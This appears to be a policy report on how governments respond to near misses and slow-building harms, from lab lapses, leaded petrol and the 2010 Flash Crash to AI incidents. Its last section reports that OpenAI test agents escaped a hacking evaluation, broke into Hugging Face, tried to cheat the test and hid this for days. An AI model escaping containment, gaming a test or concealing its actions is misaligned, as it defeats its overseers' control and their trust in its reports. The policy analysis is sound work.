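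In October the White House suspended federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The suspension came only four months after the anthrax announcement and required no new law. It lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special pre-funding review of such research.

None of the three lapses involved an experiment of this kind. But scientists had been arguing about such work since 2011, when two teams altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In July 2014 a group of them called for limits on these experiments. As Kingdon would expect, they used the lapses to support a proposal they already had, arguing that if the country's leading laboratories could lose track of smallpox, they could also lose control of a virus altered to be more contagious. The response therefore went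 beyond the mistakes, but it applied only to research that the government paid for.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, had a much more alarming near miss in 2002. In autumn 2001 the NRC, worried about cracks in reactors like Davis-Besse's, drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to wait.

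The NRC kept the reactor closed for two years, ordered closer inspections of similar reactors in February 2003 and fined FirstEnergy a record $5.45 million in 2005. It did this under powers it already had. The corrosion never became a national scandal like Three Mile Island, which suggests that a specialist regulator can respond to a near miss without much public pressure, as long as its engineers understand how close the disaster was.

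### Publicity, vividness and the power to act

| Near miss | When it became public | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | During the crisis | Hotline agreement after 8 months, test ban after 9 |
| Davis-Besse valve, 1977 | Little known before Three Mile Island | No effective warning to other plants |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The same day | New NRC rules and INPO |
| American false alarms, 1979–80 | Within days | Senate inquiry and a separate test centre |
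| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | In the 1990s | No public response |
| Laboratory lapses, 2014 | Some within weeks, one after months | Funding pause after 4 months |
| Davis-Besse corrosion, 2002 | Within days | Two-year closure and an inspection order |

In each case with a strong response, officials or companies could act without a new statute. The test ban did need the Senate's approval, but its negotiators had years of work to build on. The power to act was not enough by itself, since the NRC had it in 1977 and didn't use it. Few people then knew about the stuck valve, and nobody had shown them vividly what would have happened if the operator had missed it. Michelson had worked much of this out, but in a technical report that few people read.

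Because of selection bias, these famous cases say more about what helps than about how often governments respond to near misses.

AI companies will often be the first to know about a near miss and may be the only ones who understand it. Some incidents do become public, as the OpenAI agents' breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face did in 2026, but a failure inside a company's own computers is easier to keep secret. A duty to report such failures would help only if the agency receiving the reports had staff who could recognise a serious one and the power to stop a system from running. Without that power, the agency would have to persuade a legislature to act on a disaster that never happened, against companies that could argue that the lack of victims proved their safeguards worked.

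## Harms that build up slowly

Harms that build up slowly don't happen on a particular day, as near misses do. Car exhausts spread lead over American cities for half a century, but nobody could see the damage to children's brains on any single day. Hazards like this show what governments do when they have warnings but no focusing event.

| Hazard | Early warning | Binding control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
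| Leaded petrol | 1922, a chemist warns American health officials | 1973, first federal limits in the United States | 51 years |
| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector reports harm from the dust | 2024, American ban on the only type still imported | 126 years |
| Tobacco | 1950, studies link smoking to lung cancer | 2009, Congress lets the FDA regulate cigarettes | 59 years |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974, two chemists predict the damage | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

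The length of each gap between warning and action depends on which warning and which action are counted. Historians choose early warnings that they know proved right, but officials at the time could not know which ones would. Some governments also introduced weaker controls sooner, as Britain did in 1931 when it limited asbestos dust in factories.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped its engines from knocking. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, the company's chemist, Thomas Midgley, admitted that the company had done no experiments, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

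Leaded petrol had a focusing event, but it drew attention to the sudden poisoning of workers rather than the gradual poisoning of the public. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of one another, and 35 more had severe symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, New York banned the fuel, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Industry representatives blamed the workers' carelessness and argued that conditions on the street were nothing like those in a factory. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

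The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might change this conclusion and urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did. According to Needleman and Gee, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, funded all research on it for the next 40 years.

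Controls on leaded petrol were partly a by-product of the fight against smog. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the 1970s, and lead ruins them. According to a paper from the Oxford Lead Symposium, a meeting on lead ammunition, the EPA also limited lead on health grounds because it feared that someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The industry challenged the limits in court and lost in 1976. National surveys then showed that the average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded petrol. The EPA used this evidence to cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% in 1985, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

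Phasing out leaded petrol took longer elsewhere. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the agency began a campaign against it. Algeria was the last of them to stop, in July 2021, 99 years after the first warning.

### Asbestos

The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979. In July 1989 it ordered manufacturers to phase out almost all uses by 1997. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in October 1991. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a chemical, and the judges found that it had not properly compared a ban with milder measures. They left the ban in place only for new uses and for products that had already left the market.

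The EPA had spent ten years on the rule. After losing it, the agency did not use the same power against another existing chemical for more than two decades. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to replace it. Companies sued again. In June 2025 the agency told the court it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July, so the ban stayed in force and the lawsuit continued.

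American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 100,000 by 1989, largely because sick workers were suing. The biggest producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and by 2002 about 730,000 people had made claims. The lawsuits achieved much of the reduction that the 1989 ban was meant to achieve, but too late for workers who had already breathed the dust, because the cancers it causes often take decades to appear. A researcher who looked only for a lasting ban would miss this reduction and record 35 years of failure after 1989.

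### Tobacco

By 1954 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that cigarette makers paid that year for public statements stressing uncertainty, while in private, research they funded confirmed the danger.

In January 1964 the Surgeon General formally blamed smoking for lung cancer in a report, which he released on a Saturday partly to get into the Sunday papers. The report worked much like a focusing event, and a law followed 18 months later, close to the usual lag after an American disaster. But the law was weak. From 1966 every packet had to carry a one-sentence warning that smoking might be hazardous, and states could not require anything stronger. Tobacco companies had lobbied for the one-sentence warning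 and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet.

Lawsuits did more damage to the tobacco companies. In 1998 the four largest settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, but did not allow the FDA to ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine from them.

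### How a measurement became an event

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Other propellants were cheap, so the ban cost little. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the chemical industry resisted further limits well into the 1980s.

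In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged the lowest as possible errors. NASA then mapped a huge area of thin ozone, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

The loss had developed over several years and had not visibly hurt anyone. Yet its discovery met most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Politicians and the public learned of it at almost the same time, it revealed possible future harm, and people could locate the loss on a map. The loss was also much worse than scientists' models had predicted, so it was hard to dismiss as part of a familiar trend.

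Twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Two months before the British paper appeared, they had adopted a convention in Vienna that required no cuts but committed them to cooperate. The negotiators therefore had a forum, a network of scientists and several years of argument to build on. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

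The prospect of substitutes weakened the opposition, because a company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fight a ban. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it endorsed an international limit. Governments later tightened the treaty several times and have now phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers.

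It is unclear how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Scientists did not have strong proof that CFCs had caused the hole until just after the signing, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down its influence on the talks. The hole probably made delay harder to defend in public. The spray can ban came seven years before the hole was discovered, which suggests that governments can sometimes act without a focusing event when a cheap substitute is available.

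### Why control took so long

Slow harms are hard to see partly for statistical reasons. If a disease strikes 10 people in every 1,000 each year and a pollutant raises the number to 12, a town of 1,000 people will have two extra cases, fewer than the three or so by which the total typically varies by chance. In a population of a million, cases will rise from 10,000 to 12,000, far more than chance could explain. But 10,000 of those patients would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which 2,000 fell ill because of the pollutant. The victims cannot know that they are victims, so they cannot easily organise, sue or testify to a legislature.

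Somebody therefore has to collect data on a large population, and for lead the industry's own experts did most of this work. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory was funded by General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and fairly harmless. Critics pointed out that the other workers were exposed too. Kehoe then tested farmers near Mexico City, found lead in them, their food and their utensils, and took this as further evidence that lead in the body was normal. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

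Kehoe's error also shows how people come to accept worsening conditions as normal, which some writers fear will happen with AI. By the time anyone looked for an unexposed population to compare with, almost none was left.

Needleman and Gee's account is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies on ignored warnings. The agency gives four reasons for delay: the problems were new and difficult, officials evaluated information poorly or inconsistently, companies and leading scientists resisted, and governments favoured the short term and the status quo.

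Some of the agency's cases suggest that the last two reasons can be enough on their own. At Minamata in Japan, the chemical company Chisso released mercury into a bay, and people who ate the fish suffered severe brain damage. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and traced it to the factory's waste, but they put industrial growth first and did nothing to stop the pollution. The government didn't accept that mercury was the cause until Chisso stopped using the process that released it, in 1968. The victims lived around one bay and their symptoms were severe, so scattered victims and subtle harm can't explain the 12-year delay.

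Harms can also build up when nobody hides the evidence. From the late 1960s, towns in New England laid more than 700 miles of water pipes with a plastic lining made with PCE, a dry-cleaning solvent. Johns-Manville, the asbestos company, was one of the manufacturers. Research on PCE's dangers was already in print, but nobody discovered until 1976 that the solvent was leaking into the water. The European Environment Agency concludes that the science was never hidden but failed to produce action.

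These cases can't show how often governments ignore good warnings, because the agency mostly chose cases in which they did. Its contributors also examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to justify regulation. One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, which caused some deaths. But many of the other 84 were still scientifically unsettled or had never led to regulation, so the count doesn't mean that 95% of warnings are right.

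### Substitutes for a focusing event

Lawsuits forced change on asbestos and tobacco companies when legislatures and regulators could not. They also exposed internal documents that no agency had obtained. But lawsuits depend on people who are already ill and can trace their illness to a product, so they work poorly as an early response.

Monitoring can work sooner if someone has taken the same measurement for years. The blood surveys and the Antarctic readings were persuasive because scientists could compare them with earlier ones. DeLeo and colleagues observed with COVID-19 that when numbers rise quickly, people come to treat them as a single crisis and pay special attention to milestones such as 100,000 deaths. DeLeo and colleagues also point out that slow accumulation gives governments time to prepare. Bird flu infected few people in the 2000s and never became a pandemic, yet the threat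 led American policymakers to revise the liability rules for vaccines.

A state or another country can also act first. Minnesota restricted indoor smoking in 1975, 34 years before Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Japan regulated leaded petrol before the United States did, and both did so before Britain. Early rules elsewhere give campaigners a working example, though a national law can block state rules, as the 1965 cigarette law blocked stronger state warnings.

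### Tobacco and oil in California's AI report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models). The report argues that governments should not wait for visible harm, but should also use simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence. Its main example of companies that knew more about a danger than they admitted is the tobacco industry.

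Oil companies are another example. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Exxon's scientists later projected global warming, and 63% to 83% of their projections proved accurate, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an expert had told its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

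Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should disclose more about their safety practices and that independent experts should check what they disclose. They also recommend protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The historical cases support these proposals only in part. By 1964 the public evidence against cigarettes was strong, yet Congress required only one mild sentence of warning on cigarette packs. Academic climate projections agreed with Exxon's private ones, so governments could have known the danger without seeing the company's files. More openness would have made denial harder, but it would not have removed the companies' influence over legislators.

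The report's third case is a sudden event. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but policymakers treated the attack as an isolated incident and left the underlying weaknesses in place, although researchers had warned about them since the 1970s.

The report compares AI with tobacco and oil without claiming that AI companies share those industries' motives or that AI will follow the same path. A country can largely control cigarettes within its borders, but AI systems cross borders easily. Smokers can also protect themselves by quitting, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. The report's example of successful regulation is the seat belt, which Volvo introduced in its modern form in 1959 and the United States required in new cars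 nine years later. According to the report, society probably does not have that long to settle the rules for AI.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, which cigarette makers never did. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this openness but say it is too early to know whether the companies will live up to it. Much of it was voluntary when they wrote, so a company could have stopped publishing just when its findings became alarming.

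## Automated trading failures and the 2010 Flash Crash

Share trading is probably where governments have the most experience of regulating fast automated systems after a visible failure. By 2010, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for an estimated half or more of American share trading. On 6 May that year, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move.

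Markets were already falling that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication *FOW*, reports that between 2:41 and 2:44 these traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated. The trading raised the volume, so the fund's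 program sold faster. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when it resumed.

Many individual shares were still falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes, while an Apple share sold for almost $100,000. Some trades took place at "stub quotes", prices far from the market price that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

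### The dispute over the cause

The official report, published on 30 September 2010, blamed the large sale in a nervous market. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records that identified every account trading E-minis, and found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. If this is right, programs could cause the crash without malfunctioning. The paper's agreement with the official report is weaker support than it seems, because the report relied partly on an early version of the same research.

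In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. The official report on the crash had not mentioned him. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel in order to mislead others. His program allegedly placed four to six huge sell orders at a time and kept moving them so that they stayed just above the market price. It had run for more than two hours before the crash, with orders worth close to $200 million.

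Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examined the order records to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and the fund's sale was enough to explain what happened. But they could not rule out that other firms' programs had reacted to his orders, because they had no access to those programs and could not rerun the day without him. They also found growing delays, of up to 90 seconds, in reports of trades in a major index fund. They could not tell whether the delays had helped cause the crash or resulted from it.

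Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than prison because he had helped the government catch other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). His plea did not establish how much he had contributed to the crash.

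### Circuit breakers and checks on orders

Regulators acted long before anyone had settled the cause. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The exchanges had proposed the rules, and the SEC could approve them under its existing powers. The rules first covered companies in the S&P 500, and in September the SEC extended them to about 1,000 companies and some funds.

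These circuit breakers stopped trading only after the price had moved. Their replacement, called limit up-limit down, forbids trades outside a band around the recent average price. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012) puts the band at 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others. If offers stay at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

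The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, more than three months before the crash, so the crash can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have hastened the rule's adoption. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared this to lending a car to a friend who has no licence. The rule, which the SEC (2010) adopted unanimously that November, requires brokers to run automatic checks for orders that look mistaken or exceed a credit limit.

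| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In effect | Time from crash to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | November 2010 | July 2011 (most requirements) | 14 months |
| Limit up-limit down | April 2011 | May 2012 | April 2013 | 35 months |
| Regulation SCI (exchanges' computer systems) | March 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | 5½ years |
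| EU rules on algorithmic trading | October 2011 | May 2014 | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | July 2012 | July 2024 (complete) | 14 years |
| Regulation Automated Trading | November 2015 | Never | Withdrawn June 2020 | – |

Congress didn't have to vote on any of the American measures in the table, so legislative deadlock can't explain the differences. The circuit breakers were simple, cost the exchanges little and didn't reveal anyone's trading methods. The later measures required expensive systems or gave officials access to information firms wanted to keep private.

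### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, started using new software that a technician had failed to install on one of its eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

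The market access rule had already been in force for a year. Knight had some of the checks the rule required, but none that stopped the firm from exceeding its own financial limits. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty the agency imposed under the rule. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so the firm bore most of the loss.

Knight's failure, along with several breakdowns at exchanges, strengthened the case for Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues to test their computer systems, plan for outages and report failures to the SEC. The rule does not apply to brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

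### Rules on the trading programs

The CFTC came closest to regulating trading programs directly. Its Regulation Automated Trading, proposed in November 2015, would have required many firms that traded futures by computer to register, test their programs and keep the source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that hackers might steal it from the government. A revised version in 2016 added safeguards but did not satisfy the firms.

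In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal. Six months later it adopted three general principles, which require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading but leave them to decide how. The CFTC argued that exchanges and firms had already improved their controls and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Both points are reasonable, but the principles did not give regulators the routine access to trading programs that they had wanted.

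The European Union went further. Since January 2018 it has required firms that use trading algorithms to tell regulators, test the algorithms before use and be able to cancel all their orders at once. High-frequency traders also need a licence and must keep a record of every order.

A mistake in London in May 2022 shows the limits of such rules, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but its trading program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and share prices fell briefly across Europe. Two years later British regulators fined the bank almost £62 million. The controls prevented a much larger accident, but a check that rejected the whole order would have stopped the sale entirely.

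### Whether the safeguards worked

When the SEC made limit up-limit down permanent in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), it cited evidence that exchanges had cancelled fewer trades and that extreme temporary price swings had become less common. More than 90% of the time, a price that reached the edge of its band moved back within five seconds. Most of this evidence came from the exchanges that run the system and from the SEC's own economists. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades among smaller stocks than under the old circuit breakers, though this may have been due to faulty reference prices that the exchanges later corrected.

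The hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling as American markets opened. That day, 1,278 trading halts affected 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like shares, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Some stopped trading repeatedly because they reopened at a poor price and immediately hit the limit of a new price band. An SEC staff study concluded that the rules and the exchanges' opening procedures had made the volatility worse. In November 2017 the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a pause. They later told the SEC that the change had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018, but acknowledged that nothing like August 2015 had happened since.

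In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, a different safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes on four days. The circuit breaker dates from the 1980s, but the Flash Crash had not been severe enough to trigger it, so in 2012 regulators lowered its first threshold from a 10% fall in the market to 7%. Trading stopped and restarted as planned each time. It is hard to know whether the pauses reduced panic, since nobody can observe the same days without them. The 2020 falls also had an obvious cause outside the market, so they are weak evidence of whether the rules would prevent another crash that began with trading programs.

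Similar events have happened in markets that these rules don't cover. In October 2014 the prices of American government bonds rose and fell sharply within minutes for no clear reason. But the share price bands have lasted, and in May 2026 the exchanges unanimously proposed extending them to overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

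### The retreat from the audit trail

After the Flash Crash, regulators had to piece together what had happened from many incompatible records. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the consolidated audit trail, that would follow every order for shares and share options from start to finish. It took 14 years to complete. It doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini, so it would give regulators only part of the evidence if the same crash happened again.

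In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC reports that the database's annual budget rose to more than $248 million for 2025, over four times the 2016 estimate. The budget grew mainly because the database had to handle about ten times as many records as planned. The cost per record was therefore lower than forecast. Critics also objected to the government keeping so much information about private investors.

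Since then, the SEC has gradually reduced the database:

- In February 2025 it let the exchanges stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. An order in January 2026 let them delete the details they already held.
- In July 2025 a federal court threw out the plan for funding the database, after the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association sued. The court delayed the effect of its ruling, and the SEC began cutting costs that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).
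- In March 2026 it approved further savings, including the deletion of records more than three years old, as reported in Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).
- In April 2026 it opened a review of the whole system. In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told the exchanges that run it that more than cost savings was needed.

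Regulators can still use the database to reconstruct a recent crash, because it links each customer's orders even though it doesn't name the customer. It would be less useful in a case like Sarao's, which prosecutors brought almost five years after the crash. Not all of the database's critics want to abolish it. SIFMA, an association of banks, brokers and asset managers, recommends in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC run the database and pay for it from its own budget.

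### How far the comparison with AI goes

The steepest part of the Flash Crash took less than five minutes, too little time for officials to discuss what to do. Only a five-second pause in trading, which the futures exchange had programmed in advance, could have stopped the fall. AI systems can also act faster than people can follow, so some limits on them would have to be in place before an accident.

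The SEC and the CFTC could demand trading records from every firm involved, but they still needed almost five months to publish an explanation, and other officials complicated that explanation five years later. Investigators of an AI accident could easily disagree about its cause for just as long. An AI developer might be able to rerun its system with the same inputs, which nobody could do with the stock market, but this would help less if thousands of AI systems belonging to different companies had been reacting to one another.

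The response to the Flash Crash also had advantages that AI regulators might lack. Shares trade through exchanges and brokers that already need the SEC's permission to operate, so a few organisations could stop trading everywhere. A company can switch off AI that it offers over the internet, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades the same evening, whereas nobody can reverse a leak of private data or a death. Exchanges and brokers also wanted stability, because investors will stop trading if they expect to lose their savings in a computer error. AI companies need their customers' trust too, but a long pause in developing AI would cost them far more than a five-minute halt in one share costs an exchange.

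Circuit breakers also need something simple to measure. Exchanges track the price of every share continuously, and a 10% move in five minutes is a good enough sign of trouble even if nobody knows the cause. AI has no comparable measure of harm. A regulator could limit how much computing power a system uses or how many messages it sends, but those limits might stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Without a better measure, regulators could not copy the five-week response to the Flash Crash. They would have to rely more on testing, record-keeping and inspection, which American financial regulators took years to impose and did not always succeed in imposing.

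## How governments have responded to AI incidents so far

In July 2026, AI had an incident somewhat like the Flash Crash. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 5 December, 145 days after the attack ended, members of Congress had proposed many bills in response, but Congress had passed none.

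It is too early to call this a failure to respond. None of the ten American laws compared earlier passed within 145 days of its disaster, and the fastest, after the Sago mine explosion, took 164 days. Older AI incidents have had more time to produce laws, and several have.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face was hacked between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The company announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI had not noticed the attack until after someone notified the FBI, according to people quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

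OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test and had spent days hiding it.

The breach did little damage. The agents reached some internal data and passwords, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The breach fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, but like Three Mile Island, it was alarming mainly because of what might have happened.

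### The response in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, before the public knew about the breach, so the sponsors had a proposal ready when the problem appeared, as Kingdon would expect.

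Earlier, in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls this an awkward use of an export law and presents the bill as a remedy for both incidents.

The bill would require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to be able to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after such an incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The department would have 90 days to write the main rules, so the law could be implemented quickly.

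But the bill might not have applied to the breach, because it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and a court would have to decide. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, tried to add rules on containing models to an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

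On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent questions and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, put forward another bipartisan bill on 3 September. It would give a federal standards agency a year to write security standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Several technology companies supported the bill. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate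 AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

It is hard to say how many of these bills the breach prompted. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation of the breach. His letter to OpenAI also cited the recent warnings from Anthropic's staff (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Three other senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill, and people familiar with their talks said the resignation was the main motive (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

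Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, eleven weeks after the attack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators from both parties worried that slowing down would help China, though Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that by the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

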